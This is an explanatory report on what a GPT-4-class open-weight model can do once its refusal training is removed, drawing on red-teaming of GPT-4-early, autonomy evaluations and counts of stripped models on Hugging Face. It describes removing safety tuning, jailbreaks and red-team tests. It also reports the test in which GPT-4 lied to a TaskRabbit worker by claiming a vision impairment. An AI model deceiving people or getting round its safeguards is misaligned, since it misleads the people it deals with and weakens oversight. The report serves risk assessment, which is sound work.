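# What a GPT-4-class open-weight model can and cannot do once its safety tuning is removed

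## What is a GPT-4-class open-weight model with its safety tuning removed?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what should come next. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that it uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Meta's Llama series is the best-known Western example. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, is closed.

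Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model without permission. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and one common alteration removes that training. The result, a stripped model, is the same program with the same knowledge but without the refusals. In 2023 no open-weight model was as good as GPT-4, so anyone worried about a stripped model of that quality had to rely on forecasts. Models of that quality have been free to download since the summer of 2024.

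### Where refusals come from

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. In learning to predict text, the model also learns facts, languages, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. The resulting "base model" has no particular tendency to be helpful. It may well follow a question with more questions, as a list of questions would.

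In the second stage, post-training, the developer turns the base model into something people can use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. Safety tuning is the part of this stage that deals with harmful requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI gathered prompts that asked for things like illicit advice and had GPT-4 itself grade the replies against a written rubric. The rubric distinguished refusals in the right style from evasive or rambling ones, and harmless answers from those with forbidden content. Training rewarded the model for refusing the harmful prompts and for answering a second set of safe prompts.

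OpenAI needed that second set because RLHF can make a model, in the company's words, "overly cautious on safe inputs", so that it refuses innocuous requests. This gives people with no bad purpose a reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. The tuning still did much of what OpenAI wanted. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. Users could still get around the refusals with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, and OpenAI concluded that developers must also monitor for abuse.

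Refusal is a learned behavior stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change it. Removal is easy and reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "much easier to remove" than those of closed ones. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites research that reversed such safeguards with very little effort.

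### What comes out when the refusals go

Removing a model's safety tuning mostly doesn't make it more powerful. The best simple evidence comes from a test OpenAI ran for another purpose, which compared the GPT-4 base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. The Advanced Placement chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while the microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7% (American high-school students take Advanced Placement exams for college credit). But 13 scores rose and 15 fell, which is roughly what chance would produce, and some of the exams were short. The drop in microeconomics was only four questions out of thirty. OpenAI concluded that the model's performance on exams comes mainly from pre-training, and that seems right.

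There are two gaps in applying this result to a stripped model. First, a stripped model keeps the rest of its post-training, including the ability to follow instructions, which makes it considerably more useful than a base model. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because a base model that follows instructions poorly would have looked less capable than it was. Second, the exams contained nothing that GPT-4 would refuse. They show that the final training left general knowledge about the same, but it has to be inferred that the training also left dangerous knowledge in place, suppressing it without deleting it. Early versions of GPT-4, which outside experts tested before OpenAI had finished the safety tuning, offer more direct evidence on that point.

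Post-training does change some aspects of a model's performance. RLHF made GPT-4 much better at TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The base model's stated confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right fairly closely, but after RLHF the match was poor. Neither change seems to involve hidden abilities that refusals had been blocking.

Removing a model's safety tuning gives a person access to what the model had already learned, including its mistakes. The launch version of GPT-4 solved 3 out of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Without safety tuning, a model at that level would comply with requests for malware, but it would be no better at programming.

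Besides removing the safety tuning, someone with the weights can train the model on specialist material, which may add abilities it never had. OpenAI (2024) made this point in a comment to the US government on open weights, and argued that anyone assessing such a release should test modified versions too. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of pre-training, so that removing the safety tuning exposes less of it, but the results are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which this filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one on OpenAI's own open-weight model in which it did not work.

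### Two meanings of "unaligned"

People often call a stripped model "unaligned", meaning that it no longer refuses and does whatever its user asks. The word causes confusion because researchers also use it for a model that has aims nobody intended and may act on them against the wishes of its users and developer.

Bengio and colleagues list harm that people do with AI under "malicious use" and loss of control over an AI system under "malfunctions". The danger from a stripped model is of the first kind. The model is, if anything, more obedient than the original, and a person has to supply the purpose, choose the victim and do whatever the model cannot. The absence of refusals is not a sign of hidden aims, and a model with alarming goals could still refuse every harmful request.

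To judge what a GPT-4-class model makes possible without its safety tuning, we therefore need evidence of what people can get done with a knowledgeable, obliging and somewhat unreliable assistant. Whether some future system might pursue its own goals is a serious question, but the answer has very little bearing on this model.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of openness, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose developers publish everything. Open-weight models fall in the middle. Most developers who release weights keep the training data and training code private, and some attach licence conditions, so "open source" is usually the wrong name. But the weights are what matters for misuse, since they are enough to run the model and change it.

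A company that runs its own model can see how people use it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the same hackers could have run the model on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The argument holds even though OpenAI has an interest in making it as a seller of access to closed models, because a company can't close the accounts of people who don't need one to use the model.

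The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are and put filters around the model, which are separate programs that inspect its inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but the person who downloads the model decides whether to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says users can "trivially" disable such outside safeguards.

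A developer also can't recall open weights if it finds a fault after release. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed successor to GPT-4, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If that model had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the old one. Websites that host models can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. People have already published thousands of versions with the safety tuning removed.

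How much it matters to lose control over a model depends on how much harm the model can do. In the same 2024 comment, OpenAI wrote that the loss of outside safeguards had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its best models were not especially risky. Open weights also have benefits. They let a hospital keep its records on its own machines, and they let researchers study a model's inner workings or adapt it to a language that no large company supports.

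### What counts as GPT-4-class

GPT-4-class means about as capable as GPT-4 was at its launch in March 2023. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 then scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. It did much worse on problems that required a long chain of correct steps, such as those in Codeforces programming contests, where its rating was below the 5th percentile. It also made up facts and had little information about events after September 2021.

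Individual tests go out of date, so a combined measure is more useful for working out when other models caught up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two of OpenAI's later flagship models.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Release | Index score |
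|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | closed | March 2023 | 126.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | open | July 2023 | 113.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | open | April 2024 | 122.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | July 2024 | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | open | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | open | March 2025 | 131.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | closed | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | open | April 2026 | 151.6 |
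| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | April 2026 | 158.2 |

The first open-weight model to reach GPT-4's level on these figures was Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, followed in December and exceeded GPT-4's score by a wider margin. The date is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a plausible range of 121.5 to 134.0, and Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, falls within it. Llama 3 70B also beats OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.8. April is therefore a defensible date, but July is the safer choice.

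The number at the end of a name like Llama 3.1 405B is the model's number of weights in billions, and it largely determines what hardware the model needs. At the usual two bytes per weight, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes. In 2024, a standard data-centre graphics card held 80 gigabytes, so running the model at full precision took more than ten cards. That many are within reach of a company, a university or anyone willing to rent them, but people don't have them at home.

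Gemma 3 27B changed this within eight months. It has a fifteenth as many weights as the big Llama and scores slightly higher. Users commonly store each weight in half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but shrinks it to about 14 gigabytes. It then fits on one high-end gaming card with room to spare, so a good desktop computer can now run a GPT-4-class model. Gemma is part of a wider trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models of any kind within a year or less.

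The small models warrant some caution. A score built from public tests may overstate the ability of a model whose developers had those tests in mind, and 27 billion weights cannot hold as many obscure facts as 405 billion. For tasks that depend on obscure facts, the larger models are a fairer stand-in for GPT-4.

### How far the frontier has moved

GPT-4's level is low by the standards of late 2026. The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

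GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. At an 80% success rate, it was well under one minute. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, and by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with fourteen and a half hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that public models' skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

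The increase from four minutes to fourteen and a half hours is a factor of more than 200. At an 80% success rate, the gap is smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about an hour, roughly 100 times GPT-4's figure. Skill at long software tasks is a poor guide to how well a model writes a fraudulent letter, which GPT-4 could already do in one go. But where a harm depends on completing a long piece of work, GPT-4 is much less capable than a leading model of 2026.

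The best of these models are closed, and open-weight models follow some months behind, though estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The lag seems to be longer in computer security. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months there in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven.

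All of these figures may somewhat understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 online analysis, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private results are the better guide if developers have been training towards the public benchmarks, or if the public questions have leaked into the training text. Even ten months is much less than the sixteen months that open-weight models took to catch up with GPT-4.

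This means that if GPT-4 could do something harmful in 2023, a stripped model on a desktop computer can very probably do it now. GPT-4's failures in 2023 are evidence about models of its class, but they don't show the limits of the open-weight models people can download today.

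## What did GPT-4 do before its safety tuning?

The most direct public evidence about a GPT-4-class model without refusals comes from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and launched it seven months later. In between, the company let outside experts test versions with little or no safety tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety report that accompanied the launch, describes what these testers found. Several of them have also given their own accounts, which don't always match the company's.

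### The testers and the versions they used

OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to red-team GPT-4, which means trying to draw out harmful behaviour in order to find the model's faults. Their fields included disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, computer security, law and education. Most worked part-time. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times and found that each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and that most were paid about $100 an hour.

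Nathan Labenz, who co-founded a company that makes video adverts with AI, was an exception. He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months. He first described the experience on his own podcast, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* (2023), and gave a fuller account on another podcast, 80,000 Hours, later that year. He thought the red team was "not that good of an effort". Few people took part, and many didn't seem to know how to get good work out of a language model. One reported no improvement over GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which Labenz was sure was a mistake. If he is right, some of the failures that OpenAI attributed to the model may have been the testers' fault. Labenz had some cause for a grievance, since OpenAI removed him from the programme after he took his worries to outside friends and a board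 member, but he went on to praise much of the company's later safety work.

OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch had the full safety tuning. OpenAI left out the base model because the company's experts had trouble getting it to do anything revealing. That choice suits this report because a model stripped of its safety tuning is much more like GPT-4-early than like a base model.

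GPT-4-early is an imperfect match for a model whose safety tuning has been removed. OpenAI mentions that GPT-4-early sometimes refused innocuous requests. It was also a little less capable than the launch version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. The testing didn't cover versions fine-tuned for a particular purpose.

For many kinds of harm, OpenAI printed the two versions' answers to the same prompt side by side. It describes these examples as "cherry picked". They show that GPT-4-early could produce these kinds of answers, but not how often it did or what a person could have achieved with them. Outsiders can't repeat the tests to find out, because OpenAI never released GPT-4-early and published no details of GPT-4's size, data or training method.

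### Abuse, crime and persuasion

GPT-4-early easily wrote abusive text, including hate speech, a sexual threat, demeaning jokes about a disabled man and an appeal to join a terrorist group. OpenAI reports no real weakness in this area, and one is hard to imagine, since a threat can frighten someone without being accurate. Smaller and older models could write such text too, so GPT-4 mostly improved the quality of the prose.

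GPT-4-early answered questions about laundering money, buying unlicensed guns and killing many people cheaply. OpenAI concluded that the model posed more risk than earlier models when users wanted to find sellers of illegal goods or plan attacks. The published answers contain a fair amount of hedging. For example, the one about guns named websites but warned that some sellers might be scammers or undercover agents. Advice on crime has to be accurate to be useful, and OpenAI didn't report whether any of this advice would have worked.

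For a rough comparison, Labenz put the same opening question about mass killing to two older models. They answered it too, but superficially, and couldn't go much further. GPT-4-early could keep up a coherent conversation for ten rounds, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that it was starting to be "legitimately useful" to someone with terrible plans. In another session he posed as a man desperate to slow down AI research. The model eventually brought up assassination, and when he asked for names it supplied them, with reasons, though choosing a well-known target is not the hard part of an assassination.

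OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. Given personal details about a target, it wrote realistic messages aimed at that person. It suggested plausible ways to set two groups against each other and wrote in favour of autocratic governments in several languages. It was less useful where a propagandist needed reliable facts, because it made things up. Roya Pakzad, a human-rights researcher on the red team, told Murgia that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

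Nobody measured whether GPT-4's propaganda changed anyone's mind. OpenAI expected it to be more persuasive than GPT-3 because it was better at related language tasks. Experiments had already found GPT-3's political appeals nearly as effective as ones written by people. OpenAI's inference is reasonable, but the phrase "rival human propagandists" reflects only the testers' impression of the text.

### Computer security

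According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker in, if the code was short enough for the model to read in one go. It did poorly at writing programs that exploit those flaws. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a network, breaking into it and moving around inside, and it was worse than them at finding new vulnerabilities.

GPT-4 was better at deceiving people. Security specialists tested it on phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into handing over a password or other access. Given enough background on the target, it wrote realistic messages, and one specialist used it to draft emails to a company's employees. But it struggled to list suitable targets or use recent information, so a person still had to do the research.

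Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, looked at how the model might help with cyberattacks on military systems. She told Murgia she hadn't expected "quite such a detailed how-to", but the specialists' results suggest that much of this detail would have failed in practice. Baker (2023), a former general counsel of the FBI, suggested in *ChatGPT Unbound* that governments might use an unrestricted GPT-4 to discover weaknesses in power grids and banks before attackers did. However, GPT-4 was weak at that kind of discovery. These findings describe GPT-4 fairly well but are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

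### Chemistry and biology

OpenAI also asked experts whether GPT-4 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The clearest benefit was speed. Researching a set of questions was faster with GPT-4 than with ordinary search engines, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. The information was already public but hard to find, and the model explained it in terms a non-expert could follow. OpenAI thought the model would be most useful to people without scientific training. It could also criticise a user's plans for obtaining materials and rework some known compounds, but the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances.

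GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could make an attacker's work fail. Long answers contained more errors than short ones, and answers to requests for multi-step instructions were especially likely to be vague or inaccurate. The mistakes often sounded persuasive, which is a serious drawback for untrained people because they are the least able to notice them. OpenAI added that a weapon requires more than information, and that the materials and laboratory equipment are often difficult to get.

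The comparison with search engines is the closest OpenAI came to measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. But OpenAI didn't report the number of testers or questions, or the average time saved. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, reported that nobody had rigorously compared the model's speed with that of other methods. The testers were also experts, so the exercise doesn't show how an untrained person would have fared. To measure that, researchers need to give the model to some people and only ordinary tools to others, then score both groups, as OpenAI did in a 2024 biology trial.

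Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and a member of the red team, told Murgia that GPT-4 had proposed, at his request, a chemical that might serve as a weapon. Her article describes it as an entirely new nerve agent, but OpenAI stated that the model couldn't design new substances. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that White had connected GPT-4 to other sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, while OpenAI's statement was about the model alone.

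OpenAI describes a similar experiment that began with a harmless leukaemia drug. A tester linked GPT-4 to specialist chemistry software and a supplier's catalogue, and the system found related compounds that were for sale. The specialist software supplied much of the chemistry, and an expert had put the system together. White's compound was only a suggestion, which is far from a weapon, and neither he nor OpenAI has said that anyone made it.

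Kahn and Labenz both used versions that didn't refuse requests, and neither thought the model was catastrophically dangerous. Kahn used one for most of her ten or so hours of testing. She wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google, and she told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary." She saw it as one more tool for malicious people who would exist anyway. Labenz was badly shaken by what he saw. Still, he told 80,000 Hours that even the "purely helpful" version might help someone do something terrible, but "not like catastrophic level". Neither is a biologist, so their opinions carry less weight on biological risks than on the model's general character.

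Gaulkin also asked John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, what would happen if a version without safety measures became public. "Then all bets are off," Burden said. He was thinking of people with the resources to train the model further, for example on chemistry or on information about a particular victim. He also doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted such a weapon. The tests of GPT-4-early did not include further training, so they provide no evidence about his first point, but their results are quite consistent with his second.

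### How much the safety tuning changed

GPT-4 gave disallowed answers 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no figure for how much safety tuning reduced such answers in GPT-4 itself. On a separate test, in which models continue snippets of text from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The drop from GPT-4-early to GPT-4-launch was probably larger than 82%, because GPT-4-launch was safer than GPT-3.5, which itself seems to have been much safer than GPT-4-early. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, in November 2022, Labenz tried his old red-team prompts on it and found it far better controlled than anything he had tested before.

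During red-teaming, Labenz told GPT-4 to play a criminal who tricks people into revealing personal information. He told 80,000 Hours that the launch version still played this role without any special effort. So did later updates, until a new version in November 2023 refused his original wording. Removing the safety tuning from those earlier versions would have made little difference for a request like this, because the tuning hadn't blocked it.

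### Could it copy itself and gather resources?

All of these tests assume a person asking the model for something. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could carry out tasks by itself. ARC connected early versions of the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate jobs to copies of itself. It then investigated whether such a system, running on a rented computer with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. OpenAI reported that the model was "ineffective" at this. It also said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and to train the model further for the task, neither of which ARC had been able to do.

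In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

The model looks much less independent in the full log, which appears in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. Its instructions were to hire a human, and it had a TaskRabbit account and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out its browser commands by hand. When it got stuck and decided to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that thought with a hint about asking the worker again. The model came up with the lie itself. But the puzzle expired before the model could submit the worker's answer, and the researcher stopped the run there.

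The same team then ran a stricter test, without hints, reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built four agents by connecting models to software that let them take actions. Three agents used GPT-4, one of them a pre-release version, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. Each attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to phishing a student who had agreed to be the target. When an agent refused a task, the researchers overrode the refusal, so the results are also evidence about models without safety tuning.

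The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't recover when something went wrong. In the phishing attempt, a GPT-4 agent researched someone else with the same name as the student and filled the email with that person's details. Kinniment and colleagues judged these tasks much easier than surviving and spreading unaided, and concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of that.

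They said they had not found the upper limit of what GPT-4 could do. They expected further training, even with some other aim, to produce substantially more competent agents, and thought better supporting software might also help. Anyone can try both with an open-weight model for as long as they like.

Kinniment and colleagues also did not require a system to be able to steal its own weights, because someone might already have leaked them. The developer of an open-weight model has already released the weights. The model would still have to earn money, rent computers, install itself on them and cope with setbacks, and GPT-4 was far from able to do all of this. Its closed successor GPT-4o did no better when OpenAI tested it on similar tasks in 2024. It failed all 100 trials, though it completed some of the smaller steps.

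## How widely are stripped models available, and can their spread be limited?

OpenAI never released GPT-4-early, but anyone can now download stripped models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models of every kind. The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The firm found 3,471 original stripped models on the site and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on cheaper computers. It also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models, and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

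### What the counts cover

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to advertise missing safeguards, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This turned up 17,727 candidates. 10a Labs then used GPT-5 to sort them into original stripped models, compressed copies, blends of several models, harmful training datasets, and false alarms, which made up about 30%.

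Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against a person's, so its error rate is unknown, and it could err in either direction. A model that its maker advertises as "uncensored" may still refuse many requests. The search would also miss stripped models with less obvious names, and it didn't cover other model-sharing sites or private copies. The totals are counts of pages on the website, and two pages can hold the same weights. They are a reasonable guide to how much people openly publish on one site, but I wouldn't rely on them for more than that.

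Other counts are similar. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 pages by September 2025, including both originals and copies. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models were probably made for interactive fiction, and their refusals may never have been removed on purpose. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reports more than 6,500 for July 2026. Hugging Face had over two million models in September 2025, so the stripped ones were well under 1% of the total.

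The number of stripped models is growing quickly. In late 2025 someone released a free tool that automates the removal of refusals, which had previously taken some expertise. According to 10a Labs, the number of original stripped models published per month rose from about 89 before the release to about 338 after it. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Most of these accounts had published only one model.

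The figure for malicious applications needs more careful interpretation than the others. 10a Labs sorted the applications it found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into two groups. It classed 411 as "explicitly malicious", meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards, though the last part of that definition is rather loose. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous". It had no group for harmless applications, although 37% of the total were general chatbots and 16% were tools for processing documents. Another 16% were computer-security tools, which both attackers and defenders can use.

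A malicious design also doesn't mean that an application works or that anyone uses it. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each. People can use an application without starring it, but these don't look like widely popular criminal tools.

### How many are as capable as GPT-4?

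Neither 10a Labs nor Sokhansanj measured the models' capabilities, so there is no good count of stripped models in GPT-4's class. Size offers a clue to capability, and 10a Labs found that 41% of entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, a range that suits laptops and ordinary gaming cards. Gemma 3 27B, which scores a little above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, has more than three times as many weights as the largest of these.

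An 8-billion-weight model from 2024 was almost certainly weaker than GPT-4, since the much larger Llama 3 70B had only just come close to it. Small models have improved since, and some of the newest may be near its level. Fourteen of the 20 stripped models that Sokhansanj tested had at least 30 billion weights, but a few of them may be weaker than GPT-4 despite their size, because they descended from models released in 2023, before open-weight models had caught up with it. My best guess is that most stripped models are below GPT-4's level, with a sizeable minority at or above it.

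For anyone worried about misuse, the share matters much less than whether good stripped models exist, and they do. Stokel-Walker found stripped versions of GLM-5.3, a leading model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and of a successor to Kimi K2.6, which scored about 25 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. These models are very large, though, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that using and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. A person with one good gaming card is more likely to use a model of about Gemma's size, which is enough to match GPT-4.

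### How readily they comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 stripped models and 5 ordinary ones with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, fraud, harassment and violence. On average, the stripped models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the ordinary models with 18.8%.

The 74.1% is an average for those 20 models, not for all 8,608. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models that could still run on high-end consumer hardware. Their results varied a good deal, and size made no clear difference. One model with about 14 billion weights came fourth. The average also depends on the mix of requests. Compliance rose from almost nothing to over 75% for harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, but changed much less for requests for biased content.

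Another language model graded the answers. It counted an answer as partial compliance if the tested model didn't refuse, even when the answer was a few vague sentences with no useful guidance. The test therefore measures how often the models went along with a request, but not how often they gave useful help. GPT-4-early complied with many requests and still got much of the chemistry and biology wrong.

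Some newer stripped models seem to refuse less. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its restrictions were removed. The maker of another stripped version claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. A user who is refused can rephrase the request or download a different model.

### What people use them for

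People can have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A security specialist may need to write attack code to test a client's network, and a novelist may want a convincing murderer. Researchers who study how refusals work need models with and without them. Refusals of innocent requests also irritate people whose ordinary work involves crime, sex or violence.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports some uses for stripped models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one removal tool gave a more political reason for removing restrictions. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what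 everyone may ask, and thinks that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, it would entrench their power.

The report also describes harmful use, though its public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. Hunter was more worried about the encouragement these models give than the information. Some stripped models respond to a violent plan with enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person closer to carrying it out.

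Nobody knows how widely stripped models are used, because they run on people's own computers. People sometimes cite download figures instead, but these are a poor guide to the number of users. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 stripped-model pages, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Hugging Face counts downloads for each page but doesn't publish how many people made them. A user who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day may download it every time. But one download can supply many people if someone runs a chatbot on the model or shares the file. The download counter was also missing or hidden for nearly a tenth of the pages.

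Even an exact count of users would be a poor measure of harm. Some people try a stripped model once out of curiosity, and others use one for months to write erotic fiction. A would-be criminal still needs a victim and a workable plan, and might have managed just as well with a search engine. The absence of a visible wave of harm doesn't prove that stripped models are safe either, because a victim rarely knows which program wrote a fraudulent message. To learn how much harm stripped models add, researchers have to look at crimes and controlled tests rather than file counts.

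### Taking models down

Hugging Face could delete a stripped model, but other copies would usually remain. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, and other people tend to make them. Only 24% of the accounts that publish originals also publish compressed copies. Many copies are also on sites that Hugging Face doesn't control.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so removing those accounts would affect far more files than removing three typical publishers of originals. One of the three, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that further copies of these files remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

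The larger problem is that the original open-weight model, with its refusals intact, is still legitimately available, so anyone can download it and make a new stripped version. Michigan Public reports that this can take as little as a few minutes with the latest tools, and that the developer of one such tool is already working to keep it available if websites start removing stripped models.

Still, deletion may do some good. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers by skill and resources, and observe that the least skilled depend on others to do the difficult modifications. Alan Woodward, a computer-security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal can remove the safeguards alone, but that this is very different from offering the result to everybody.

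10a Labs' data on applications fits this view. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began months before the removal tool caused a surge in new models, and it coincided with improvements in the software and websites that make models easy to run. If convenience attracts users, inconvenience should deter some of them, but mostly casual users, who are probably not the people to worry about most.

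#### The dispute over Hugging Face's policy

In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face seemed to be applying its rules inconsistently. The company's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This doesn't necessarily ban stripped models in general, since someone may have removed the refusals for another purpose.

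In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The account that posted it kept several other models, including another stripped version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Other accounts continued to offer models openly marketed for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the rest. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has brought more attention to the issue.

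George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, called stripped models "certainly problematic". Woodward called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". The developer of a removal tool replied that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, said he felt "a bit torn".

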